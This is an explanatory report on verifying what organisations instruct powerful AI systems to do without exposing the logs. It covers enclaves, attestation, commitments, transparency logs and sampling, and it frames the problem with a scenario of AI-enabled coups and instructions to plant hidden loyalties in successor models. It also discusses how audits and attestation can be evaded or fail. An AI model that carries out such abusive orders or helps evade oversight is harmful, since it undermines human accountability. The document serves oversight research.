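# Auditing how AI is used without exposing the records: structured transparency and privacy-preserving techniques

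## What overseers want to check and why the records are hard to share

Structured transparency means controlling who can learn what, when, and how they may use it, so that information can serve its intended purpose without being open to misuse. The secret ballot is an old example, since it makes the count public while keeping each person's vote private. Researchers have tried to apply the idea to artificial intelligence since at least 2023, and one of the harder applications is checking what a company or government office tells a powerful AI system to do. Overseers could settle many questions about abuse by reading the records of those instructions, but doing so would also expose trade secrets, people's private lives and state secrets. The people who hold the records therefore have reasons, some of them good, not to share them.

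The worry behind such checks is that an AI system that faultlessly follows the instructions of its principals, the people or bodies it works for, will also carry out an abuse they order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a state, describes the extreme case. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, civil servants and engineers, any of whom can refuse, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all. This scenario assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed when the study was written. Less capable AI would be enough for a smaller version of it. A later Forethought post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, recalls that South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024, and argues that each official a machine replaces is one fewer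 who might do the same.

Many of the safeguards that *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends depend on outsiders knowing how AI systems are used. It recommends that developers disclose who is using their systems, for what, and with how much computing power. When the systems are used for military work or AI research, trusted outsiders would get a detailed version and the public a redacted one. Independent auditors would have enough access to confirm that the disclosures are accurate and the redactions fair. Developers should also log activity and check it against each user's duties, since some misuse is visible only across many sessions. A model might also decline research requests that could serve good or bad ends until several people have approved them.

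At least one developer has stated a similar aim. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) says authorised reviewers should be able to understand how AI contributed to a government decision while classified and private information stays protected. In the coming year, the company plans to pilot tools for examining the inputs, outputs and tool use behind such decisions, but there are no results yet. It disclaims any role in overseeing the government.

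### Ten million instructions a quarter

Suppose a developer does not release its most capable model to the public. Its staff and a few government customers together send the model ten million instructions a quarter. The model has few restrictions because researchers and intelligence officers complain when it refuses.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The government customers fall slightly outside that definition, but the rest of the paper's account fits. The internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from anything on sale, some people inside the organisation have privileged access to it, and outsiders know very little about what happens there.

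Now add an overseer, which could be a regulator, a court, a legislature, a board or a foreign state. It might want the developer, here the audited party, to back up four kinds of claim about the quarter:

- An identity claim, that the model and instructions that ran are the ones somebody examined or published. "The model that answered from July to September is the one the national AI institute tested in June, under the standing instructions on our website."
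- A completeness claim, that every use appears in the record. "The log contains every instruction that reached the model, including those from the chief executive's office."
- A content claim, that the recorded uses did or did not include a given kind of request. "No instruction asked the model to build a hidden loyalty into its successor."
- An authorisation claim, that the right people approved a given kind of request. "Two named officers approved every request to break into a foreign network before the model began work."

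Most people care most about the content claim, but it is of little use without the others. A search that finds no forbidden request proves nothing if such a request went to a second copy of the model, or was made during an afternoon when somebody had switched off the log. The developer may also never have had part of the log, because government contracts often require the company to retain no data, as Forethought points out. In that case, only the government customer could supply the missing part.

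### Who loses if the developer hands over the log

A good log reveals a great deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and the system's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. For the developer in the example, that log would be a record of its research, including failed ideas, that a competitor would pay for. The government's log would include targets, sources and gaps in its own defences. Users also type things into such systems that they would not put in an email. The instructions can also mention people who never used the system, such as a suspect, a patient or a journalist's contact, and who will not be present when lawyers negotiate access.

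Courts have already ordered disclosure on a large scale. On 5 January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, out of the tens of billions it keeps, to news organisations and others suing it over copyright, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Two months later a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The dispute is about copied articles, not abuse of power, but it shows that an overseer who can compel disclosure and has no better tool will ask for logs in bulk.

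### The five parts of structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides the general framework. It starts from an observation by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum and others that people care more about whether information flows appropriately than about restricting it. For example, a patient tells a doctor things she would not tell an employer. Under the paper's definition, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset standards for who may know what. The paper divides the task of achieving this into five parts.

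Input privacy lets somebody process information without seeing it. In the example, the overseer's search program would run over all ten million instructions, but neither the overseer nor the operator of the machine would read any of them. One way to do this is homomorphic encryption, which does arithmetic on data that stays encrypted but requires a lot of computation. Secure multi-party computation splits the work among parties, none of whom sees the whole, and needs less computation but more communication between them. A third option is a secure enclave, a sealed region of a processor. The overseer may need privacy too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues this for outside evaluators of proprietary models, whose privacy has had particularly little attention. The argument also applies to audits of use, since staff who knew the search terms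 could word their requests to avoid them.

Output privacy concerns what the recipient can work out from the answer. An overseer allowed to ask only how many requests concerned foreign networks learns one number, but an overseer allowed to ask this for every office and every hour can reconstruct much of the log. Removing names, the safeguard in the ChatGPT case, is weak protection. Trask and colleagues warn that anyone with enough other data can sometimes reverse it, and a classified order can still reveal secrets without the names. The main technical tool is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise to statistics so that the result hardly depends on any single record. It works well for a census but badly in this example, because an overseer looking for one forbidden instruction among ten million needs an answer that changes when that instruction is present.

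Input verification establishes where the data came from, for example that the entries being searched came from the model's servers in August and were not written later by the compliance department. Output verification establishes that the developer ran the search the overseer specified over the whole log and did not alter the result. Trask and colleagues give the example of a tax auditor, who now has to read a firm's cash flows to find fraud. They argue that combining output verification with input privacy would let the auditor learn only the result of the fraud test.

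Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. If the developer alone can withdraw a question, or the regulator alone can add one, the protections from the other four parts won't last. As with a safe-deposit box that needs two keys, the developer, the regulator and a judge might each hold a share of a digital key, so that nobody can run a new question until all three consent.

"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" compares structured transparency to posting a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, and leaving sensitive details out of the text provides output privacy. A signature verifies the input, a wax seal verifies the output, and a safe with a combination lock represents governance. The comparison is useful, but it assumes a willing sender, and the audited party may not be willing.

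They also address only how to achieve an information flow, not which flow is right. They concede that people could build a perfectly enforced flow for a bad purpose, so one has to ask for whom it is ideal. Regulation has not settled this either. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) criticizes even the most detailed rules for leaving unclear what must be visible, to whom and under what conditions.

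### Four problems with sharing records

The copy problem is that whoever receives information controls what happens to it next. Once a regulator has the log, a clerk can leak it, a litigant can demand it, and the next government inherits it. The law can punish misuse afterwards, but Trask and colleagues accept that no technique will ever fully solve the copy problem.

Bundling is another difficulty, because an overseer may be unable to verify one fact without seeing other information. Someone proving her age at a bar shows her whole driving licence, including her address, because a birth date cut out of the card would convince nobody. Similarly, a developer may have to reveal a request to prove that two officers approved it. OpenAI fought the New York order partly on this ground. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, it argued that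 whole conversations expose far more than the single prompt-and-answer pairs at issue in an earlier case against Anthropic.

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, added the edit problem, which is that a recipient cannot tell whether the holder of a piece of information altered it before passing it on. Their example is a model that somebody modifies after its audit. The problem is worse for records of use, because the party that keeps the log is usually the one with the strongest motive to edit it.

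The usual answer to all three is a trusted third party who looks at everything and reports only what matters. This creates the recursive oversight problem, in which the overseer also needs oversight. An inspector who read all ten million instructions would know more about the state's secret work than most ministers do. Trask and colleagues argue that the new techniques can remove this problem because a small outside body could audit information it never sees. But their examples are medical research, electricity meters and credit scoring, none of which involves a government trying to hide something.

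Bluemke and colleagues applied the framework to AI governance and proposed five uses. One is proving that the model in service is the one an auditor approved, which is an identity claim. Another is monitoring a model's outputs, in a therapy app for instance, without reading what any user wrote. This resembles a content claim, except that the model's owner does the checking. In a third, a firm could share control of a model with an outside party, which would then know how and when the model is used. The other two are outside research on advanced models and a market in regulatory tests. Bluemke and colleagues want all five to run on compatible, open software, so that a record from one audit can be used in the next check.

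### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three basic tools from cryptography deal with the edit problem.

A hash is a short string that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any size. With one common method, it is 64 characters long whether the file is a memo or a large model. Changing a comma in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends hashing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) straight after training and storing the hash in several safe places, so that anyone can later confirm that the weights have not changed. A matching hash supports a claim about which model is in use but doesn't prove it, because the stored file could be intact while a different model responds to instructions.

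A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer produces it with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature came from the private one. If each approving officer signs the hash of the request, the overseer has evidence for a claim that the request was authorised. The signature is evidence that somebody used the officer's key, but not that the officer read the request.

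A commitment is a short published value that fixes a record without revealing it. In a simple version, the developer takes the day's log *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes the hash of the two together, *c* = H(*r*, *m*). If the developer later has to reveal the log, it gives the overseer *m* and *r*, and the overseer recomputes the hash and compares it with the published value. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short log, hash the guess and see whether it matches. If the developer rewrites an August log in October, the new version won't match the value published in August. However, if the log already had gaps when the developer committed to it, the commitment doesn't reveal them.

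### Auditing a model and auditing its use

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) defines AI auditing as a structured assessment of whether the past or present behaviour of an entity, such as a piece of software or the company that runs it, meets set standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes narrow audits, in which auditors give a system different inputs and study its outputs, from broad audits, in which they examine how the organisation behind the system governs itself. Even a broad audit may not cover how the system is used. For example, an auditor can confirm that the developer has an approvals procedure without learning what anyone asked the system for.

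Auditing a model means testing how it behaves, while auditing its use means finding out what people told it to do. When testing a model, the auditor writes the questions, so they contain no user's secrets, and can repeat them. An audit of use has to rely on what the log retained of events that happened once, on the audited party's machines. A model that passes every behavioural test can still be used to draw up lists of the president's critics, if the tests never covered that request or if it was disguised as routine research. *AI-Enabled Coups* also makes this distinction, recommending "alignment audits" to look for hidden objectives in a model and, separately, logging and reviewing what users do with it.

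Most working demonstrations of privacy-preserving audit so far belong to the first kind. The practical example in Bluemke and colleagues is the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, a project of Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand. It planned to let outside researchers examine the companies' recommender systems through PySyft, a software library first built to run analyses where the data is held, without sending the data to the analyst. The researchers were to study the recommenders themselves, which is very different from checking what a company's executives had told an AI to do.

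## The case for running the audit inside secure enclaves

An overseer can search the developer's log without seeing it by running the search on a machine that neither of them can look into. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA already sell chips with secure enclaves, and cloud companies rent out servers with these chips. Supporters of this approach argue that overseers could therefore start confidential audits with existing hardware.

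McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, argue that an enclave gives two guarantees: nobody outside it can see the data, and everybody involved can check that the system is doing what its operator claims. They think the second guarantee would let an auditor and an AI company agree on a computation without having to trust each other. They have a commercial interest, since their company, Tinfoil, provides enclaves for running AI models.

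The main alternatives are homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a security review by the consultancy NCC Group for Google, explains why neither will work for AI models yet. Both can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more work. If an AI model is going to read the log, some chip has to process the text in readable form, and an enclave can at least limit who else sees it.

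### How an enclave audit works, step by step

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether anyone asked for a hidden loyalty in any of the developer's ten million instructions. The developer holds the log, and the regulator has written a search program. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in detail for tests of models, and the same steps would apply here.

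1. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory. It creates a new key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so a cloud employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and recent ones from NVIDIA have a similar mode. As Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, explain, the main processor and the GPU agree on a shared key and encrypt whatever passes between them.

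2. The machine measures its software. Each layer takes a hash of the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the search program.

3. The chip signs the hashes. Its signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it, and the manufacturer publishes certificates vouching for that key. The signed report is the remote attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, and a random number from whoever asked for the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The GPU signs a separate report about itself.

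4. The regulator and the developer each check the report. They confirm that the signature is genuine, that the random number is theirs and that the hashes match the software they agreed to run. To find out which hashes to expect, they can compile the public source code themselves, as long as compiling it always produces exactly the same file. Otherwise they would know that some fixed program was running, but not which one.

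5. Both parties release their data. The developer encrypts the log so that only the enclave can open it, using the public key from the report. The regulator can do the same with its search terms. Neither sends anything until its own check has succeeded.

6. The enclave decrypts the log and runs the search. In the design that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose, this happens in a sandbox, so that a malicious program can't interfere with the rest of the enclave.

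7. The enclave releases the one answer that the parties agreed on, such as a count of matching requests, and then shuts down.

Schnabl and colleagues add a signature to the last step. The chip would sign the answer together with a hash of the records and a hash of the search program, and the enclave would post the signed statement in a public log. If the developer later claimed that the search had covered a different set of records, anyone with those records could compute their hash and compare it with the signed one.

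The parties can't rebuild everything. The chip's lowest layers of firmware are closed-source, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer for those.

### What an attestation proves

An attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software. However, *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that this software can still contain vulnerabilities or backdoors.

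Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of an enclave built with remote login switched on, which an administrator could use to change the program after the chip has signed its report. Schambach and colleagues describe a similar problem with Kubernetes, a common tool for managing servers, whose administrators can normally open a session inside a running enclave. Their system withholds the decryption keys until the application itself has passed a check, and it disables the function that would copy out the application's memory.

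Both sides therefore need to read the code before they approve it. That is easy when the program is a few lines long and contains no secrets, as in the classic example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. It is harder when a company's code for running its model is a trade secret, or when an auditor wants to hide its scoring method. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side redact parts of its code. The enclave would confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which come from public software libraries and cannot send data out.

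Redaction would help less in an audit of use. If the regulator hid its search terms, the developer could confirm only that the program returned a single count, not what it was counting. A regulator could use a hidden search to find out whether the developer was working on a particular product, so the developer would probably want a judge or another third party to see the terms first.

### Three tests on models

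In 2024 OpenMined, the non-profit behind PySyft, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test across two organisations of using the enclave mode in NVIDIA's H100 GPU to evaluate AI. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its private ones, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. A researcher wrote the evaluation using mock versions of the model and the data. The two organisations read and approved the code, then an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it and sent the result only to the researcher.

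The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but because the model and the data were already public, it couldn't test whether either would trust an enclave with something valuable.

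Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, built their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. They tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and it answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

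The prototype processed only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a difference of about 48 times. The paper's summary gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but its detailed results show that this figure compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, with no enclave involved. Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU, since the same number of processor cores outside an enclave processed only 2.04 tokens a second. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a finished version on GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't built one.

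Their design would also help with audits of use. Once a model has passed its audit, a user can send it a prompt inside an enclave and receive a signed statement with the reply. The statement links the prompt, the reply, the model and the model's audit result. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such statements in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. This would support an identity claim for every answer, which is much stronger evidence than an inspector's quarterly visit would provide.

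The first tests with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. Keeping the questions secret was meant to stop them from leaking into a model's training and inflating its later scores.

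In one evaluation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts these evaluations with the 2024 trial, in which neither side was protecting anything confidential.

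The protocol follows the steps above, with some additions. One party rents the enclave and gains only one extra power, the ability to switch it off. Each side can upload a mock version of its model or test so that the other can write code that works with it. The enclave runs nothing until both sides approve, and they decide beforehand whether one or both will receive the result.

Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge several limits. AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect, because rewriting Gemini's code to use only public components would have been too much work. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. In theory, the evaluators only had to trust that the cloud provider and the chip maker would not conspire against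 them, but they had to trust Google much further because it owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. Outside verification may become easier. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, is providing attestation independent of Google's.

The technical report gives no scores or running costs. As in 2024, the parties seem to have found the technology easier than the paperwork. Trask, Messing and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

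All three tests examined models, not records of how people used them. In the AVERI evaluation, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers that came out of the enclave and judged the answers themselves. This was harmless because no user had written the questions. If a regulator decrypted the matching entries in the developer's log, it would be reading the material that the audit was supposed to protect.

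### How much an enclave slows the work down

Trask, Messing and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, a figure they take from a 2023 NVIDIA article. Published measurements vary a lot.

| Measured by | Model and hardware | Effect of the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, four processor cores, no GPU | 10% fewer tokens per second |
| Schambach and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, one H200 GPU | 35–74% longer between tokens, 11–38% longer until the first token |
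| McCann-Sayles and Verma | about 744 billion parameters, eight H200 GPUs | 6.7% slower in ordinary use, 33.4% slower with a tool reading the model's internal activity |

The numbers in the last row come from Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels that ran its tests on Tinfoil's platform.

Most of the variation arises because the GPU calculates at close to full speed, but everything that passes between it and the main processor has to be encrypted and copied extra times. Schambach and colleagues found that the slowdown shrank as they raised the number of requests sent to the GPU at a time from 1 to 64, because the GPU then spent more of its time calculating. Longer inputs also reduced the slowdown in producing the first token.

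The same cause explains both results for the largest model. Producing one token takes hundreds of separate GPU operations. Normally the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction, so little has to cross the encrypted link. The tool that Pour Demain used to look inside the model works only with this shortcut turned off. With the shortcut off and no tool attached, a run inside the enclave took 33.1% longer than the same run outside one, so the tool accounted for little of the gap. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could keep the shortcut for most of the model.

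Attestation takes little time. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds for the processor and GPU together, but they ran everything on one machine to avoid network delays. They also had to skip some checks because their processor was a pre-production version and their software didn't recognise all of the GPU's measurements.

Speed doesn't look like a serious obstacle to auditing the ten million instructions. Suppose the average entry is 200 tokens long, so the log has two billion tokens, and every token costs the same to process. At the Cambridge prototype's speed and price, reading the log would take about 140 machines three months and cost around $116,000. One ordinary GPU, at the speed given in the same study, would take just under four months and cost about $2,400. If an enclave doubled that time, three GPUs could still finish within the quarter. These figures are for a small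 model, and a regulator would probably want a larger one to recognise requests disguised as routine research. The company could still afford the audit, because it already pays for its best model to answer all ten million instructions, and the auditing model would only have to read them once.

### Services that let outsiders check the software

Two large companies already use enclaves or similar hardware to let people check which software handles their requests. Both did so to protect users' privacy, but the method is close to what is needed to verify an identity claim.

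Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device sends a request only to servers that can attest to running software listed in a public log. Outsiders can detect it if Apple removes an entry from the log, and Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of listing it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download a version and run it on their own computers.

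Trail of Bits' *PCC*, written before Apple had released any code, called the security design excellent but warned that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher received $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw, which can let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. The flaw illustrates a limit of attestation, since a server can prove exactly which software it runs even when that software has a vulnerability.

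In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data, and a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in use. Apple alone still decides which software its devices will trust. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), the full protections were due to arrive gradually over the summer.

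Google's service is less open to outside checks. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes hashes of its server software in a public ledger before the software handles any requests. However, a phone accepts a server because the server can use a certain key, and Google's internal systems decide which servers may use that key. When the service launched in November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

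Anderson and colleagues spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, though the AMD enclaves it relies on were outside the scope of their review. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google could still expose their data if it decided to as an organisation. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model. This level of protection may be enough for a user worried about hackers or a dishonest administrator, but an overseer has more reason to worry because it wants to check the organisation as a whole.

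Neither service would be enough for an audit of use. Apple's servers delete each request once they have answered it, and they have no general-purpose logging system. Google also discards user data at the end of a session. A user can learn something about which software answered, but an overseer who came back three months later would have no records to search. The developer in the example would need servers that both attest to their software and keep a sealed log.

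A new format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to produce records of roughly this kind for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), a TRACE record is backed by a chip's signature and links the hardware an agent ran on, the software, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. The enclave company OPAQUE developed the format with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft, and in August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced it would oversee the standard.

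TRACE would be useful because it gives different companies' records a common form, so an overseer wouldn't have to learn a new system for each company. A record of the policies in force might also support a claim that certain requests were authorised, if one of the policies required two officers to approve them. TRACE's supporters report nearly 135,000 downloads of its software library in ten weeks, but downloads don't show how many organisations use it or whether any overseer has relied on a record.

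### Applying the method to the developer's log

Enclaves help most with the identity claim. The developer would run its model in enclaves from July to September and keep the signed reports, which would include hashes of the model's weights and standing instructions. The regulator would compare these with the hashes that the national AI institute recorded during its test in June. If they match, the regulator knows, without seeing the weights, that those enclaves ran the tested model. It doesn't know whether the developer was also running another copy elsewhere with no log.

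The nearest real example for the content claim is a system Google uses to study how people use Recorder, its transcription app for Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that the developers wanted to know what people were recording, such as reminders or business meetings, without reading the transcripts. The system takes transcripts only from users who have agreed to share data to improve the product.

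Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how Google analyzes AI transcripts inside enclaves. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it. A key service, itself inside an enclave, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log, so Google can't quietly apply different rules to different users. Inside an enclave, a small AI model sorts each transcript into a topic and then clears its memory before the next one. Another program counts the topics and adds random noise, and Google sees only the noisy totals.

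Unlike the three tests on models, this working system analyzes real usage records while keeping them sealed. An overseer could borrow several parts of it. The key service also counts and limits how often each upload contributes to a result, which would help stop a regulator from reconstructing the log through thousands of narrow questions. Outsiders can check the rules without Google's cooperation, though Cheu and colleagues warn that the system does not yet prevent leaks through indirect signs such as timing or the length of the encrypted data.

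But Google built it for a different purpose, and two of its features would have to change. One is the noise added to its results. In Lagzdin and Ramage's example, the privacy setting is ε = 1, which means roughly that adding or removing one user's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7. That protects someone's voice notes well, but a search of the developer's log would need an exact answer. Without the noise, protecting the log's secrets would depend on how narrowly the parties had drawn the question.

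Google can also change the question whenever it likes. The policy fixes how the system adds up the answers and how much noise it applies, but not the instructions that tell the AI model what to look for. This makes sense for Google because the noise protects users whatever the question is. In the audit, however, a small change of wording could turn a search for hidden loyalties into a search for trade secrets, or into one that never finds anything. The regulator and the developer would have to fix the exact instructions in advance, and probably the model too.

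Google has shown on real usage records that an enclave can release keys only to approved programs, have an AI model read the text, and return only totals. Google chose the questions, and users had agreed to share the data. No outside overseer in these systems and trials has queried a company's or government's own log, or received an exact answer about a single entry. Checking an authorisation claim should be technically simple, since the search program could look for two officers' signatures beside each request to break into a foreign network, but nobody has reported trying this in an enclave.

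## The case for committing to records before anyone asks to see them

An enclave can search only the log that the developer loads into it. If the regulator asks for an audit in October, the developer has had up to three months to delete an embarrassing instruction from July, and even a perfectly sealed search of the edited log would not find it. Some researchers therefore want the organisation to commit to each entry as it writes it, without anyone having to read the entry at that stage. A court or a later government can decide years afterwards which entries to open, and the organisation can't change them in the meantime.

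The main attraction of committing to records early is that it requires little of the audited party. A company that would never hand over ten million instructions might agree to publish 32 bytes a day. Early commitment might also deter abuse, because an official tempted to give an improper order can't know who will be in power when somebody opens the record.

### Tying ten million entries together

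The simplest method is a hash chain. The developer makes a commitment *c* to each entry, then hashes each commitment together with the previous result:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The last hash depends on every entry before it. Anyone who wrote it down on 30 September can detect a later attempt to change, remove or reorder an entry.

A chain is inefficient when the overseer wants to see only one entry. To prove that entry 3,000,000 belongs to the chain, the developer would have to supply the commitments for the seven million entries after it so that the overseer could recompute the final hash. At 32 bytes each, those commitments total 224 megabytes.

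A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The developer puts the commitments in a row and hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, remains. Each level of hashing halves the number of hashes, so ten million entries need 24 levels, which have room for 16,777,216.

To prove that an entry is in the log, the developer opens that entry and supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The regulator combines the entry's commitment with its neighbour, combines the result with the next neighbour, and so on up to the root. If the final hash matches the published root, the entry was in the log. The proof is 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes in total, and a laptop could build the whole tree in minutes. Because every commitment contains its own random number, the neighbouring hashes reveal nothing about other entries.

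### Public logs and independent witnesses

The developer also has to publish the root in a way that it can't later take back. One option is an append-only log, a public list that its operator can extend but not edit. With each new root, the operator supplies a short proof that the new tree contains all of the old one, unchanged.

The web has relied on such logs for years. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed file stating that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 attackers compromised DigiNotar, one of the companies that issue certificates, and it began issuing malicious ones. The encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency* traces the present system to that incident. Issuers now record certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they never requested. DigiCert says Google's Chrome browser required issuers to log every certificate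 of this kind by 15 June 2026.

Outsiders do use the logs. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* reports that SSLMate, a monitoring company, keeps a 51-terabyte database with the contents of every Certificate Transparency log. The company's owner used it to investigate faulty certificates after somebody reported one on a public mailing list.

An operator could still cheat by showing the regulator one version of the log and everyone else another, which the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda calls a split-view attack. To defend against this, independent parties called witnesses check that each new root extends the last one they saw, then sign it. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a user trusts a root only once enough witnesses have signed it. For the developer's log, the witnesses might be a university, a newspaper and a foreign regulator, none of whom would see any instructions.

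Witnesses can't judge what is in a log. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains, a witness to a log of firmware (the software built into devices) could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate, so separate monitors have to check. AI records would also need monitors, but their job would be much harder. A bank can recognise a false certificate in its own name because certificates are public, whereas outsiders would see only commitments to the developer's instructions. Lavagnino (2026), in *What Makes a Log Transparent?*, describes these logs as a way to detect inconsistencies and respond to them, which works only if someone is able to detect them.

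The logs can also fail. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that five organisations operate the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, and that some failures have forced operators to retire a log. Operators also close logs deliberately. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs in February 2026. An overseer who might not ask questions for ten years should therefore keep its own copies of the roots. This would be easy, since the 92 daily roots for July to September would take up less than three kilobytes.

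### Opening a random sample

Once the developer has committed to its log, the regulator can pick entries at random and require the developer to open them. The choice has to come after the commitment, and from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery draw. Otherwise the developer could alter the chosen entries before committing to them.

If a fraction *p* of the entries are abusive and the regulator opens *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one abusive entry is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 0.1% of entries are abusive and the regulator opens 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The method works much less well for rare abuses:

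| Abusive entries among ten million | Chance that 3,000 openings find one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 2.6 million |

Sampling suits an overseer who suspects a widespread practice, such as routine use of the model to profile journalists. It would almost certainly miss a single instruction that asked for a hidden loyalty. Even if the log held ten such instructions, the regulator would have to open a quarter of it to have a good chance of finding at least one, which is close to the bulk disclosure everyone wanted to avoid. Even a sample of 3,000 requires somebody to read that many real instructions, some of them classified.

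The regulator could improve its chances by sampling where abuse is more likely. Suppose all ten abusive instructions came from one office that sent 20,000 during the quarter. Opening 3,000 of that office's entries would give the regulator about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the ten. This would require the developer to commit to a label showing where each instruction came from, and the labels would have to be accurate.

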